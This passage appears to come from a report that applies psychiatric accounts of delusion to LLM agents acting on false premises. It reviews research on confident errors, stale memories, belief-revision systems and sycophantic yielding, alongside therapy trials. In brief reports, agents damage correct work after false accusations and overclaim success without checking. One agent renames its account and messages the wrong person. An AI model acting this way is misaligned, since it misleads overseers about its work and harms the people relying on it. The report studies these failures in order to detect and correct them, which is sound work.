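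Sutradhar and Roger found something similar in Qwen3-8B. When the prompt contained a false fact, the model sometimes went along with it but nearly always said where the fact came from. When the researchers used a method that translates the model's internal activity into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no false fact. They then trained the model on documents about many false facts, each with its fact in the prompt, to see whether it would learn to believe any new fact placed there. They counted a response as belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. However, the model gave up these beliefs under pressure more readily than models trained on a single fact. After similar training, a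 larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with new facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

These results may not carry over to an agent's notes, because most of the false facts contradicted something the models already knew. A model that knows Ottawa is the capital of Canada has a reason for doubt when it is told that the capital is New York. Nothing a model learned in training contradicts "Alex has the question". Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their models believed what they were told about their own situation, since a model may act on such a fact simply to go along with it.

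Where a belief is stored doesn't determine whether it is fixed. A man with severe memory loss might read in his diary every morning that his brother is abroad, and he will believe it for as long as he has the diary. Suppose his brother then walks in. The man's belief is fixed in the way a delusion is if he decides that the visitor must be an impostor, but not if he is delighted to see his brother home. The equivalent for an agent is seeing good evidence against a false note while the note is still in place.

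A false premise can also last a long time in an agent that is easy to persuade. Suppose the premise appears in five places, such as the goals, the plan and several summaries. The agent accepts a correction and has an independent 80% chance of fixing each copy. It will fix all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Otherwise, it may later read a remaining copy, believe it again, and write it into the next summary. This may explain some of the long fixations in the Pokémon game.

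## How to detect a false premise under each account

A consistent plan can rest on a false premise. A reviewer who checked only whether the waiting agent's plan followed from its beliefs would have approved it, even though the agent had renamed its own account and written to someone else. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to compare the premise with something outside the plan.

### Consistent and confident errors

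Another consistency check is to ask a model the same question many times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this check misses. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers from the same model and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

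Semantic entropy, a common measure, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the spread is zero, just as it would be if the model always gave the correct answer, Canberra. When errors were inconsistent, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 82–92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors the figure was 36–54%, where guessing would give 50%.

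A second model can help, because models often differ in which errors they repeat. Llama-3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to spot errors from a model's internal activity. On unfamiliar questions, it ranked self-consistent errors correctly about 75% of the time, and about 83% when it could also use a second model's activity. These results come from quiz questions, though, and two agents that read the same false note may both believe it, even if their networks are very different.

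A model's confidence can mislead in the same way. Xu and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in correct answers. The table shows what share of two models' errors on general-knowledge questions met this definition.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 21% | 23% |
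| Agreement among repeated answers | 32% | 42% |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 49% | 72% |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 78% | 30% |
| Confidence stated in a later reply | 77% | 28% |

The larger model made fewer errors overall (25% of its answers, compared with 40% for the smaller model), but on three of the five measures a larger share of its errors were confident. Averaging the third measure with agreement among answers helped somewhat, reducing that share to 34% for the larger model.

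A detector that flags answers below the threshold will, by definition, miss all of these errors. Raising the threshold would catch some of them but also flag more correct answers.

Asking the model to be careful removes most low-confidence errors. When given the strictest instruction to admit ignorance, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 70% of the questions it had got wrong with low confidence, but only 40% of those it had got wrong with high confidence. Asking models to reconsider their answers also worked less well on high-confidence errors.

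Comparing answers across models worked better. Accepting Llama's answer only when at least one of three other models agreed removed 41% of its high-confidence errors and 65% of its other errors. Requiring all three to agree removed 84% of the high-confidence errors, but the share of questions that Llama answered correctly fell from 69% to 31%.

### Three tests

Each of the three accounts of delusion suggests a different way to look outside an agent's plan for signs of a false premise. Psychologists developed the accounts to explain patients' delusions, so using them to test agents is this report's inference.

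| Account | Observable sign | Test | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor | The premise comes from an old, missing or second-hand source, and the agent drops it on seeing a current one | Trace the premise to its source and date | The source is out of date, but the premise is still true |
| Two-factor | The agent keeps the premise despite decisive evidence, and does the same on unrelated subjects | Present strong contrary evidence on several subjects and measure how far each belief falls | The agent gives up a true belief because someone challenged it, or keeps a false one because it was told to play along |
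| Prediction-error | Results differ from what the agent expected, and its beliefs move too little or too far | Record the expected result before acting and compare it with what happens | The result is late or noisy |

### Tracing a premise to its source

If the only fault is a bad input, an investigator should be able to find it by checking where each premise came from and whether it is still current. Recording a source for every stored fact could have helped with this in 36 of the 95 failed runs described earlier. But an agent with hundreds of stored facts can't check them all, and it may choose the wrong ones to check.

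Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested the choices of agents that had each inherited six short memories about a business and could look up the records behind two of them. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company must not use it again. A newer record withdrew the ban, but the memory still included it. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

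The agents looked up the record behind the ban in 20% of cases, less often than the 33% expected from choosing two memories at random. When the same memory contained no ban, they looked up the record 67% of the time. They seem to have treated the ban as settled. When the ban was out of date, 77% of their decisions followed the old memory.

All 32 agents that had chosen to look up the newer record decided in line with it. When Nakayashiki replaced one of each agent's two choices with the record behind the ban, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. For ten other models, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. The one-factor account would predict this, since the agents reasoned well from whatever record they had. Leaving the ban unchecked was not necessarily unreasonable either, because an agent may expect most bans to remain in force.

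Allowing more checks solved much of the problem. Agents reached the critical record 5% of the time with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. Showing the date of the latest record beside every memory didn't help. Three of the memories had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change mattered.

One sentence telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they are considering did help. With two checks, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the rule suited the test because the outdated ban applied to the most tempting action. Agents following it could miss an outdated memory that contains no ban, such as the old location of a settings file.

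Some systems test a premise directly against the world, whatever its source. *StateMirror* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a coding agent's next action, such as that a file exists, and tests them before the action runs. In *Ego2World* (2026), a simulated kitchen agent looks again at any object it needs but hasn't observed for a set number of steps. Both methods work only for premises that software can test. A program can easily confirm that a file exists, but a premise like "Alex has my question" needs a check designed for it.

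Tracing can also raise false alarms, because a premise may be true even though its source is no longer valid. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate B had both, and the models always chose B at first. When the researchers withdrew B's priority, B was still the correct choice because of the score, but the models stayed with B only 47% of the time. In the version where someone else had the highest score, they correctly switched after the withdrawal 93% of the time.

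Many of the models had dropped a conclusion after losing just one of the reasons for it. Having them write a brief reason before answering raised the figure from 47% to 75%, while instructing them to review the remaining evidence helped less. An agent that finds an outdated source should therefore check what else supports the premise before dropping it.

### Passing on doubts

An up-to-date source can still contain a guess that the agent treats as fact in a later step. Small doubts also add up. If a plan depends on five independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

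Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, developed a way to pass the doubt along with the conclusion. One copy of a model reads part of the evidence and produces several candidate answers. It passes on each candidate with a probability and a compressed record of the model's internal activity. A second copy never sees the original evidence, but it receives new evidence in stages and revises the probabilities. In one version, the revision starts with a weighted average:

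new support = (1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence.

α sets how much the new evidence counts. A learned correction then raises or lowers the support for each candidate, and the method rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the first copy gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, while the new evidence alone would give A 0.2 and B 0.8. If α is 0.6, the support for A is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 and the support for B is 0.56, so B moves slightly ahead before any correction. A second copy that had received only "the answer is A" would have had no information about how weak the case for A was.

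Shi and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions with two small models. In all eight comparisons, its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than four earlier methods did. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, Qwen3-8B got 83.1% right with the method, compared with 78.7% with the best earlier one. After the least certain 30% of answers were set aside, 91.9% of the rest were right, compared with 81.6%. Averaged across the settings, the method processed 61% less text than a rival that makes the model write reflections.

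The method's two main limits are that it needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outside users, and that it can't recover an answer that wasn't among the original candidates. For one set of questions, the candidates came from four sampled answers. If the model made the same mistake in all four, the candidates would not include the correct answer, so this method can miss self-consistent errors too. The experiments used quiz questions divided into stages, so they don't show how well the method would work in an agent carrying out a long task.

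### Giving the agent decisive evidence

Before showing an agent evidence against its premise, the investigator should work out how far the agent's confidence should fall. On the made-up figures used earlier, seeing Mike Chen's name should have cut the waiting agent's confidence that Alex had its question from 95% to about 9%. If its confidence had dropped only to 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1), the agent would have treated 200-to-1 evidence as though it were about 13-to-1.

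Repeating the test on unrelated subjects would show whether the weakness is general. An agent that underrates evidence about files, dates and people probably has weak belief evaluation, but one that underrates evidence about only one premise may have many copies of that premise in its notes. The false ideas used in the other tests need support as strong and persistent as the first one had, because even weakened evaluation can reject most odd ideas.

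Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, ran a test of roughly this kind with 31 false claims about biology, history, physics and other subjects. Groups of five copies of a model discussed a claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, as if it were settled. They received a correction at the fourth turn. GPT-4o mini groups abandoned the false claim in 44% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups in 27%.

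Telling each copy to find a different flaw in the group's view raised GPT-4o mini's rate to 62% but didn't help Gemini. In a sample of responses to this instruction, 94% of Gemini's kept the false claim and gave new reasons for it, compared with 24% of GPT-4o mini's. That resembles a patient explaining away contrary evidence. But these models had almost certainly learned that lemons don't cure cancer, so their responses may have gone along with the discussion without reflecting a false belief. Fictional facts, or facts about the agent's own task, would test belief better.

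A general bias can also be detected without knowing which beliefs are false. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures belief entrenchment, the systematic tendency of a model's reasoning to strengthen whatever it already leaned towards. The measure relies on the principle that nobody should be able to predict which way a rational agent will revise its beliefs. If a model starts with 70% confidence on each of many questions and its average confidence rises to 80% as it reasons, it is reinforcing its starting opinions. This could reveal weak evaluation across many subjects, but not which premise is false.

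The investigator should also check whether the agent revises its conclusion after acknowledging the evidence against it. In *DERELAB* (2026), several models correctly identified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but, in the same turn, answered that the conclusion still followed.

An agent can also have the opposite problem and give way to any challenge. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five Gemini models review code, then told them the code was wrong without naming a fault. The models' confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. A drop in confidence after such a complaint is therefore almost no evidence that a premise was false.

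In another of Bui's experiments, the models spoiled 55% of good reports after a mistaken complaint. When they had recorded their claims and confidence before seeing the complaint, and had a rule for using that record, they spoiled only 12%. They still fixed 23 of 25 flawed reports, compared with 24 without the record. When they wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 45% of the good reports. An investigator should therefore record what the agent believes, and why, before showing it any evidence.

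It is also safer to run the test on a copy of the agent's work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), false accusations led agents to damage correct work in as many as 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was right.

### Recording what should happen

On the prediction-error account, the agent should record what it expects before it acts, so that a surprising result can reveal a false premise. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a system that predicts the result of an agent's draft action. If the agent then chooses a different action, the system makes a new prediction before that action runs.

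A simpler method checks whether an action had its intended effect, which could catch a failed command that an agent thinks has worked. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a separate check after each action reports whether the effect is present, absent or unknown. The "unknown" result is useful because some systems take time to show a change, and an agent that mistook the delay for a failure might send the same payment twice.

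Such checks can help a lot. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), when agents made a computer-aided design in one attempt and reported on it, 64% of their claims of success were right. When they had to measure the design before claiming success, 96% were right, although they claimed success less often. The benefit varies between models. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the result made the final reports of Qwen and DeepSeek agents more accurate, but not those of a GPT agent.

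The expected result has to depend on whether the premise is true. Predicting "The chat program will accept my message" would not have helped the waiting agent, since the program accepts messages to Mike as well as to Alex. Predicting "The conversation will show Alex's name" would have exposed the mistake at once. If the agent had predicted "Alex will reply within ten turns", the silence would have been a warning, though a slow colleague could also cause it.

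Even a clear mismatch may not change what the agent does. The agents that Engländer and colleagues studied often did not use the planted solutions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely notice their own first mistake, and recommends using a separate model to find it. Luo and colleagues also use a separate checker, because an agent may repeat its existing errors when it updates its beliefs. But the agent in their system decides how to respond to the checker's feedback, so an agent with poor belief evaluation could still reject a correct warning.

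### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a premise has a 5% chance of being false, a check costs 1 unit, and an undetected error costs 50. Without the check, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units. A check that always works saves those 2.5 units, for a net gain of 1.5 after its own cost. If it catches only a fraction d of errors, the net gain is

2.5d − 1.

The net gain is zero when d is 0.4, so the check isn't worth running if it catches fewer than 40% of errors. If it catches 80%, the net gain is 1 unit.

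False alarms reduce the gain. If the same check wrongly flags 10% of true premises, and each false alarm adds 4 units of work, the expected extra work is 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.38 units. The net gain falls from 1 to 0.62.

Flagging premises that an agent states with below-average confidence can do more harm than good, even if the check takes no effort to run. Suppose the agent's false premises resembled Qwen2.5-7B's quiz errors, 78% of which came with above-average stated confidence. The check would catch the other 22% and prevent 0.55 units of loss. If it also flagged half of the true premises, the false alarms would add 1.9 units of loss.

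A false alarm usually matters less than a missed error that causes permanent damage. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends checking actions before they run and accepting some false alarms, because an agent can retry a blocked action but may never notice one that silently did the wrong thing.

A premise that is almost certainly true can be more worth checking than a doubtful one. If a premise has a 20% chance of being false and a mistake would cause a loss of 5 units, the expected loss is 1 unit. If another premise has only a 1% chance of being false but a mistake would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units. The agent should check the second premise first if both checks use the same resources and work equally well.

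## How to correct a false premise under each account

If a bad input is the only fault, the remedy is to replace it, along with everything the agent derived from it. If the agent should have rejected the premise but didn't, it needs better belief evaluation, which a separate checker could supply. The evaluator that rejected impossible targets in the grid games was such a checker. If the agent gives evidence the wrong weight, someone has to raise or lower that weight. The household agents' procedure of writing down an expectation and comparing it with the result comes closest to doing this.

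Matching these remedies to the accounts is an inference. An agent may need more than one remedy, although on the two-factor account either of the first two should help.

### Why a new action is not enough

Telling a stuck agent to do something else can leave its false premise in place. If someone had told the agent waiting for Alex Turner to search the company wiki, it would have searched, found nothing and probably gone back to waiting, because it would still have thought that Alex had received its question. Restarting an agent from an earlier point often has the same weakness, and would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs described earlier.

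*EvoBelief* illustrates the problem with an imaginary chemistry agent that believes a compound is stable up to 120 °C, when the compound actually breaks down at 100 °C. Telling the agent to use a lower temperature fixes the synthesis but not the belief, so the agent may later ruin the sample with a method of analysis that heats it. Correcting the belief would protect the synthesis, analysis, storage and shipping.

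A corrected belief may not stay corrected if the agent's notes still contain the old one. Suppose that whenever the software summarises the record, an agent with the right belief has a 10% chance of picking up the false one again, and an agent with the false belief has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake. In the long run the agent will be wrong

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

of the time. Doubling its chance of noticing mistakes reduces this only to 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Removing the false statement from the notes reduces it to zero once the agent has noticed the mistake. Capgras patients who relapse may have a similar problem, since their bodies still don't respond to their spouses.

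If someone deletes the false note and another document brings the same claim back, there will be no record that it was already rejected. It is safer to keep the note, mark it as withdrawn and add the reason.

### How therapists test a delusion

In 1952 the psychiatrist Aaron Beck described a man who completely gave up a long-standing system of persecutory beliefs. *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions* attributes this mostly to questioning the beliefs and testing them against reality. Therapists used to worry that discussing a delusion directly would make it worse, but cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis grew out of this approach. *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect on delusions?* explains that the therapist questions both the delusion and the beliefs that may have triggered it or keep it going, such as the patient's beliefs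 about other people.

A recent version, the Feeling Safe Programme, treats a persecutory delusion as an unfounded belief about a threat. The therapist helps the patient build up and test a rival belief, that he is safe enough. A man who thinks his neighbours plan to attack him might go out only after dark. Each quiet night fits his delusion, because he can put his safety down to the precaution. If he walks to the shop at midday and nothing happens, a prediction based on the delusion has failed. Patients usually work first on problems that may keep the fear going, such as worry and poor sleep.

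Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, randomly assigned 130 patients to six months of this therapy or of befriending, in which the same psychologists chatted with them supportively about everyday topics. Average conviction in the delusion fell from 87% to 49% with the therapy and from 86% to 60% with befriending. So conviction fell about two thirds as far without any planned testing of the belief, through company, the passage of time or the patients' usual care, which for nearly all of them included antipsychotic drugs.

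After statistical adjustment, the therapy's advantage was 10.7 percentage points. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the variation in individual scores. Freeman and colleagues used the variation at the start of the trial, which was small because only patients with at least 60% conviction could take part, and report an effect size of 0.86, which is usually considered large. Using the much greater variation at the end gives about 0.34. They report an effect size of 1.20 for the overall severity of the delusion. A year after the trial began, the difference in severity remained, but the difference in conviction was no longer statistically significant.

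The lower figure is close to the average for this kind of therapy. Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues (2024) reviewed meta-analyses in *Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders*. The best-supported estimate for delusions, from 27 trials, was an effect size of 0.36 at the end of treatment. The evidence that the effect lasted was weak or inconsistent.

### What the trials suggest about the accounts

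Freeman and colleagues also estimated how much of the therapy's effect on conviction came through other changes in the patients. Greater willingness to admit that they might be mistaken accounted for 94% of the effect, and a reduction in strange experiences for only 7%. (They analysed each change separately, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.) These figures seem to be only weak evidence for working on the evaluation of the belief rather than its source. Admitting that you might be mistaken is almost the same as being less convinced, so the 94% figure isn't surprising. And the therapy didn't clearly reduce strange experiences, so the trial can't show what would happen if a treatment did.

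Other treatments target one part of the problem more directly. Metacognitive training tries to improve the thinking habits linked to delusions, so it is the closest human equivalent to strengthening belief evaluation. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* reports that three of five meta-analyses found a reduction in delusions, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 0.64, but it rates all of this evidence as weak. Therapy for past trauma might count as repairing the source if the trauma caused the delusion. *Trauma-focused psychological interventions for psychosis* reports an average effect size of 0.44, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

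Therapy that treats the emotions around a delusion and leaves the belief alone has had less success. In *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026) gave 47 patients up to 25 sessions of such therapy while another 47 waited. The treated patients worried less, slept better and had higher self-esteem, but their delusions did not improve significantly more than those of the waiting group. The estimated effect size was 0.45 in favour of the therapy, but the margin of error included both no effect and a large one.

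Hardly any of this evidence concerns monothematic delusions. The Feeling Safe trial excluded people with organic syndromes, which ruled out patients whose delusions come from brain damage. Only four of its 130 patients, and only six of the 94 in the emotion-focused trial, had delusional disorder, the diagnosis for people whose only major symptom is delusions.

Research on Capgras delusion consists largely of reports on single patients, as Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues note in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (2019). They found 34 more cases in a mental health service's records, after an earlier search elsewhere had found 84. *Clinical picture and treatment implication in a child with Capgras syndrome* (Mazzone, Armando and colleagues, 2012) is a typical treatment report. It describes an 11-year-old girl who improved while taking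 an antipsychotic and antidepressants, but she might have improved without them. The trials therefore give some support to testing beliefs, but they don't show what would cure Capgras delusion, which has shaped the theories more than any other delusion.

### Testing a rule before relying on it

EvoBelief does something similar to the therapist's tests for an agent's beliefs about how its environment works. The language model itself doesn't change. The system keeps a separate list of rules, which starts out empty, and builds it up as follows:

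1. The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it.
2. If the result is different, or if the agent doesn't know something that affects its next decision, the system writes down possible explanations. The chemistry agent's compound might have broken down because of the temperature, the heating time or the container.
3. The system states each explanation as a testable claim: under these conditions, this action will have this result.
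4. Later events may happen to test the claim, or the agent can run an experiment. It decides beforehand which results would count for the claim and which against it.
5. The claim becomes a rule only after it has held up in independent tests, on separate occasions and with different objects. The event that first suggested it is never enough.
6. If a rule later fails, the system narrows it, suspends it or retires it, but keeps the evidence.

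If an action succeeds because the agent followed a rule, the system doesn't count that success as new support for the rule. This makes it harder for the agent to become convinced of a belief by acting on it, as the model with the slot machines did.

A household agent that had to cool a mug tried to do it at a countertop, expecting this to work. Nothing happened, and it hadn't finished the task when it reached the limit of 50 decisions. With EvoBelief, the agent had already learned from bread and lettuce that it had to stand at the open fridge to cool something, so it went there first and finished in ten decisions. Over 134 household tasks, rules learned this way raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%.

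Another test checks whether the system can drop a rule that used to be true. In a grid game, only one of three keys opened a door, and after 20 of the 40 rounds the working key changed without notice. The table shows Haiku's success rate before and after the change in three versions of the game.

| Version | Without learned rules | With EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must shut the door and empty its hands before lifting a box | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
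| The agent must unlock the door, then open it with empty hands | 2% → 0% | 78% → 82% |
| An easier control version | 48% → 50% | 83% → 78% |

When the old key stopped working, the system retired the rule about it, went back to experimenting and found the new key. In a version that couldn't run experiments, the most important rules never gained enough support, and the agent did no better than it had without any rules.

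EvoBelief also helped GPT-5.4 with tasks in which the model had to discover a physical law from its own measurements and use that law to set up a reactor. With EvoBelief, GPT-5.4 completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other methods completed none.

EvoBelief doesn't discuss delusions, so matching it to an account is an inference. It starts with a prediction error, but in the grid game the agent had to run experiments as well as notice the error. Most of the system consists of fixed procedures for deciding which ideas deserve belief, so it is mainly a remedy for the second factor.

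This approach is limited because experiments can be costly or irreversible. An agent shouldn't run a command to find out whether it deletes the real database, for example. The tests also apply to rules about how the environment works in general, but EvoBelief keeps beliefs about the present situation, such as "Alex has my question", in a separate record that doesn't go through the same tests.

### Checking the picture and getting unstuck

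Luo and colleagues' system, Progression of States, deals with the present situation. The agent keeps a written list of the relevant people and objects, their condition and how they are related. Each entry has a source and a confidence level. The agent also lists what it still needs to find out and do, and picks one of these items to work on next.

After each action, the agent drafts an update and revises it using feedback from the Belief Sentinel, the consistency checker described earlier. The Sentinel is another form of outside belief evaluation, so it fits the two-factor account best. The recorded sources would also help with the one-factor remedy, since they make a bad input easier to trace. Both matches are inferences. The Sentinel uses the same language model as the agent, so the two may miss the same errors.

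A consistent picture can still leave an agent stuck, so the system also calculates a health score from the last few steps:

health = 1 − P × (the larger of S and R).

P is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurs. The system calculates health separately for missing information and for unfinished work, and uses the worse result. The waiting agent needed one address and never got closer to it, so P and S would both be 1 and its health would be 0. If half of an agent's gaps had stayed open and 40% of its steps had made no progress, its health would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, provided R was no higher than 0.4.

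When the score falls too low, the system works out how the agent is stuck. If nothing is changing, the system rules out the action that isn't working. If the agent is repeating a cycle, the system breaks it, and if the agent is no longer working on the gap, the system directs it back. The system also requires the next action to produce new evidence or a useful change, depending on the kind of gap.

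This recovery step changes the agent's next action, which would not correct a false premise on its own, but it is more promising because it also demands new evidence. It would have made the waiting agent stop and look for information about the repository. The agent might have found its mistake by opening the staff directory or rereading the conversation header, but guessing more web addresses would have left the premise in place.

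The table compares agents that had only their full history with agents that used Progression of States. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or problems diagnosed correctly.

| Tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 |
| Long multi-step tasks (LOCA-Bench) | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 |
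| Finding faults in software services (RCA-100) | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 |
| Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

Removing either part of the system lowered Qwen's success on household tasks, from 88.8% to 73.9% without the consistency check and to 73.1% without the recovery step. In medical diagnosis, though, removing the consistency check lowered performance by less than one percentage point for every model. A general instruction to recover worked less well than instructions matched to the way the agent was stuck.

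The improvement requires processing more text. When Qwen looked for faults in software services, the system processed about five times as much text as an agent that had only its history.

### The opposite error

Making an agent easier to correct can also make it easier to mislead. Bui tries to avoid this with Thinking-in-Bets, in which an agent records its claims, evidence and confidence before reading a complaint. The agent's next step depends on both that record and the complaint.

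| Confidence in the claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask what failed | Test the reported fault and revise only if the test finds it |
| Less than 50% | Ask a question before changing anything | Fix that part and leave the rest alone |

In the code reviews described earlier, where the complaint named no fault, the models wrongly reversed their judgments on 12.2% of the requirements that the code met. With Thinking-in-Bets, they did so once in 6,130 cases. Both the record and the rule for using it were necessary. With only the record, the models still treated every complaint as an order to change their answer, and with only the rule, they had to judge the code afresh after reading the complaint.

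Simply telling a model to be stubborn makes it reject valid corrections too. Bui gave models equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints about their answers to difficult academic questions. The more firmly the instructions told them to keep their answers, the more hints of both kinds they rejected. Thinking-in-Bets did at least as well as the best of these instructions on every model, judged by the average of the rates at which models resisted mistaken hints and accepted valid ones. Across the four models tested, it raised that average from 57–72% to 63–79%.

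How stubborn an agent should be depends on how often the objections it receives are valid. Suppose a stubborn agent resists 95% of mistaken objections and accepts 60% of valid ones, while a yielding agent resists 70% and accepts 95%. If one objection in ten is valid, the stubborn agent responds correctly 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) and the yielding agent 72.5%. If nine in ten are valid, the stubborn agent responds correctly 63.5% of the time and the yielding agent 92.5%.

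Recording beliefs in advance could also entrench a false premise. In a test on financial questions, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and defending it against a helpful hint made them less accurate. A mistaken complaint can also be copied into a later record as though somebody had checked it. The record therefore protects true beliefs only if the confidence recorded in it comes from real checks. For example, "I read Alex's name at the top of the conversation" describes a check, while "I wrote to Alex" may only repeat the premise.

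Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, report a similar trade-off in how models keep track of a user's opinions. They wrote 2,400 simulated histories in which a user talks to a model over 10 to 50 sessions. In some, the user changes their mind because of new evidence, and in others nothing happens that should change it. One score measures how well the model follows the real changes, and another how well it avoids drifting when there is no new evidence. When the models could look up earlier sessions, GPT-4o was best at following changes (0.83) but scored only 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at resisting drift (0.81) and scored 0.74 for following changes.

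This is weak evidence for a general trade-off. The trade-off appears only among the top three of the seven models, all of which date from 2024. Among the other four, the models that were better at following changes were also better at resisting drift. The printed formula for drift compares the model's change with the user's, but the user's opinion isn't supposed to change in these sessions. If it doesn't change at all, the formula gives every model a perfect score. BeliefShift measures what a model thinks the user believes, which may have little to do with how the model revises its own beliefs. Bui's experiment is better evidence because it made the same models more or less stubborn and measured both kinds of error.

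BeliefShift also found that looking up earlier sessions improved models' scores for following changes by 0.09 on average but hardly affected their scores for drift. Access to the old record did little to help a model judge whether there was a good reason to depart from it.

### When nobody knows the cause

Someone who finds an agent acting on a false premise usually won't know which account fits. The evidence suggests trying the remedies in this order:

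1. Stop any action that can't be undone. Record what the agent believes, how sure it is and why, before telling it that anything is wrong.
2. Check the premise against a current source. If it is false, correct it everywhere it appears, including summaries, goals and plans, and mark the old version as withdrawn.
3. Let a copy of the agent continue, and check what it now believes. If it has accepted the truth and still does the wrong thing, look for the fault in its planning or its goal.
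4. If the false belief survives or comes back, look for a copy of it that you missed. If there isn't one, show the agent decisive evidence, and if that fails, have a separate checker judge the evidence and block actions that depend on the premise.
5. Change how much weight the agent gives to evidence only after finding out whether it gives too much or too little. Test it with both reliable and unreliable signals.

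Correcting the source comes first because it is cheap and affects only one belief. A separate checker can cost several times as much to run as the agent. Changing the weights comes last because it affects everything the agent believes, and a change in the wrong direction would make the error worse.

When nobody can check the premise, the agent should look for an action that makes sense whether or not the premise is true. The agent waiting for Alex could have sent the question again in a new conversation, which would have been a normal reminder if Alex had already received it and a first request if not.
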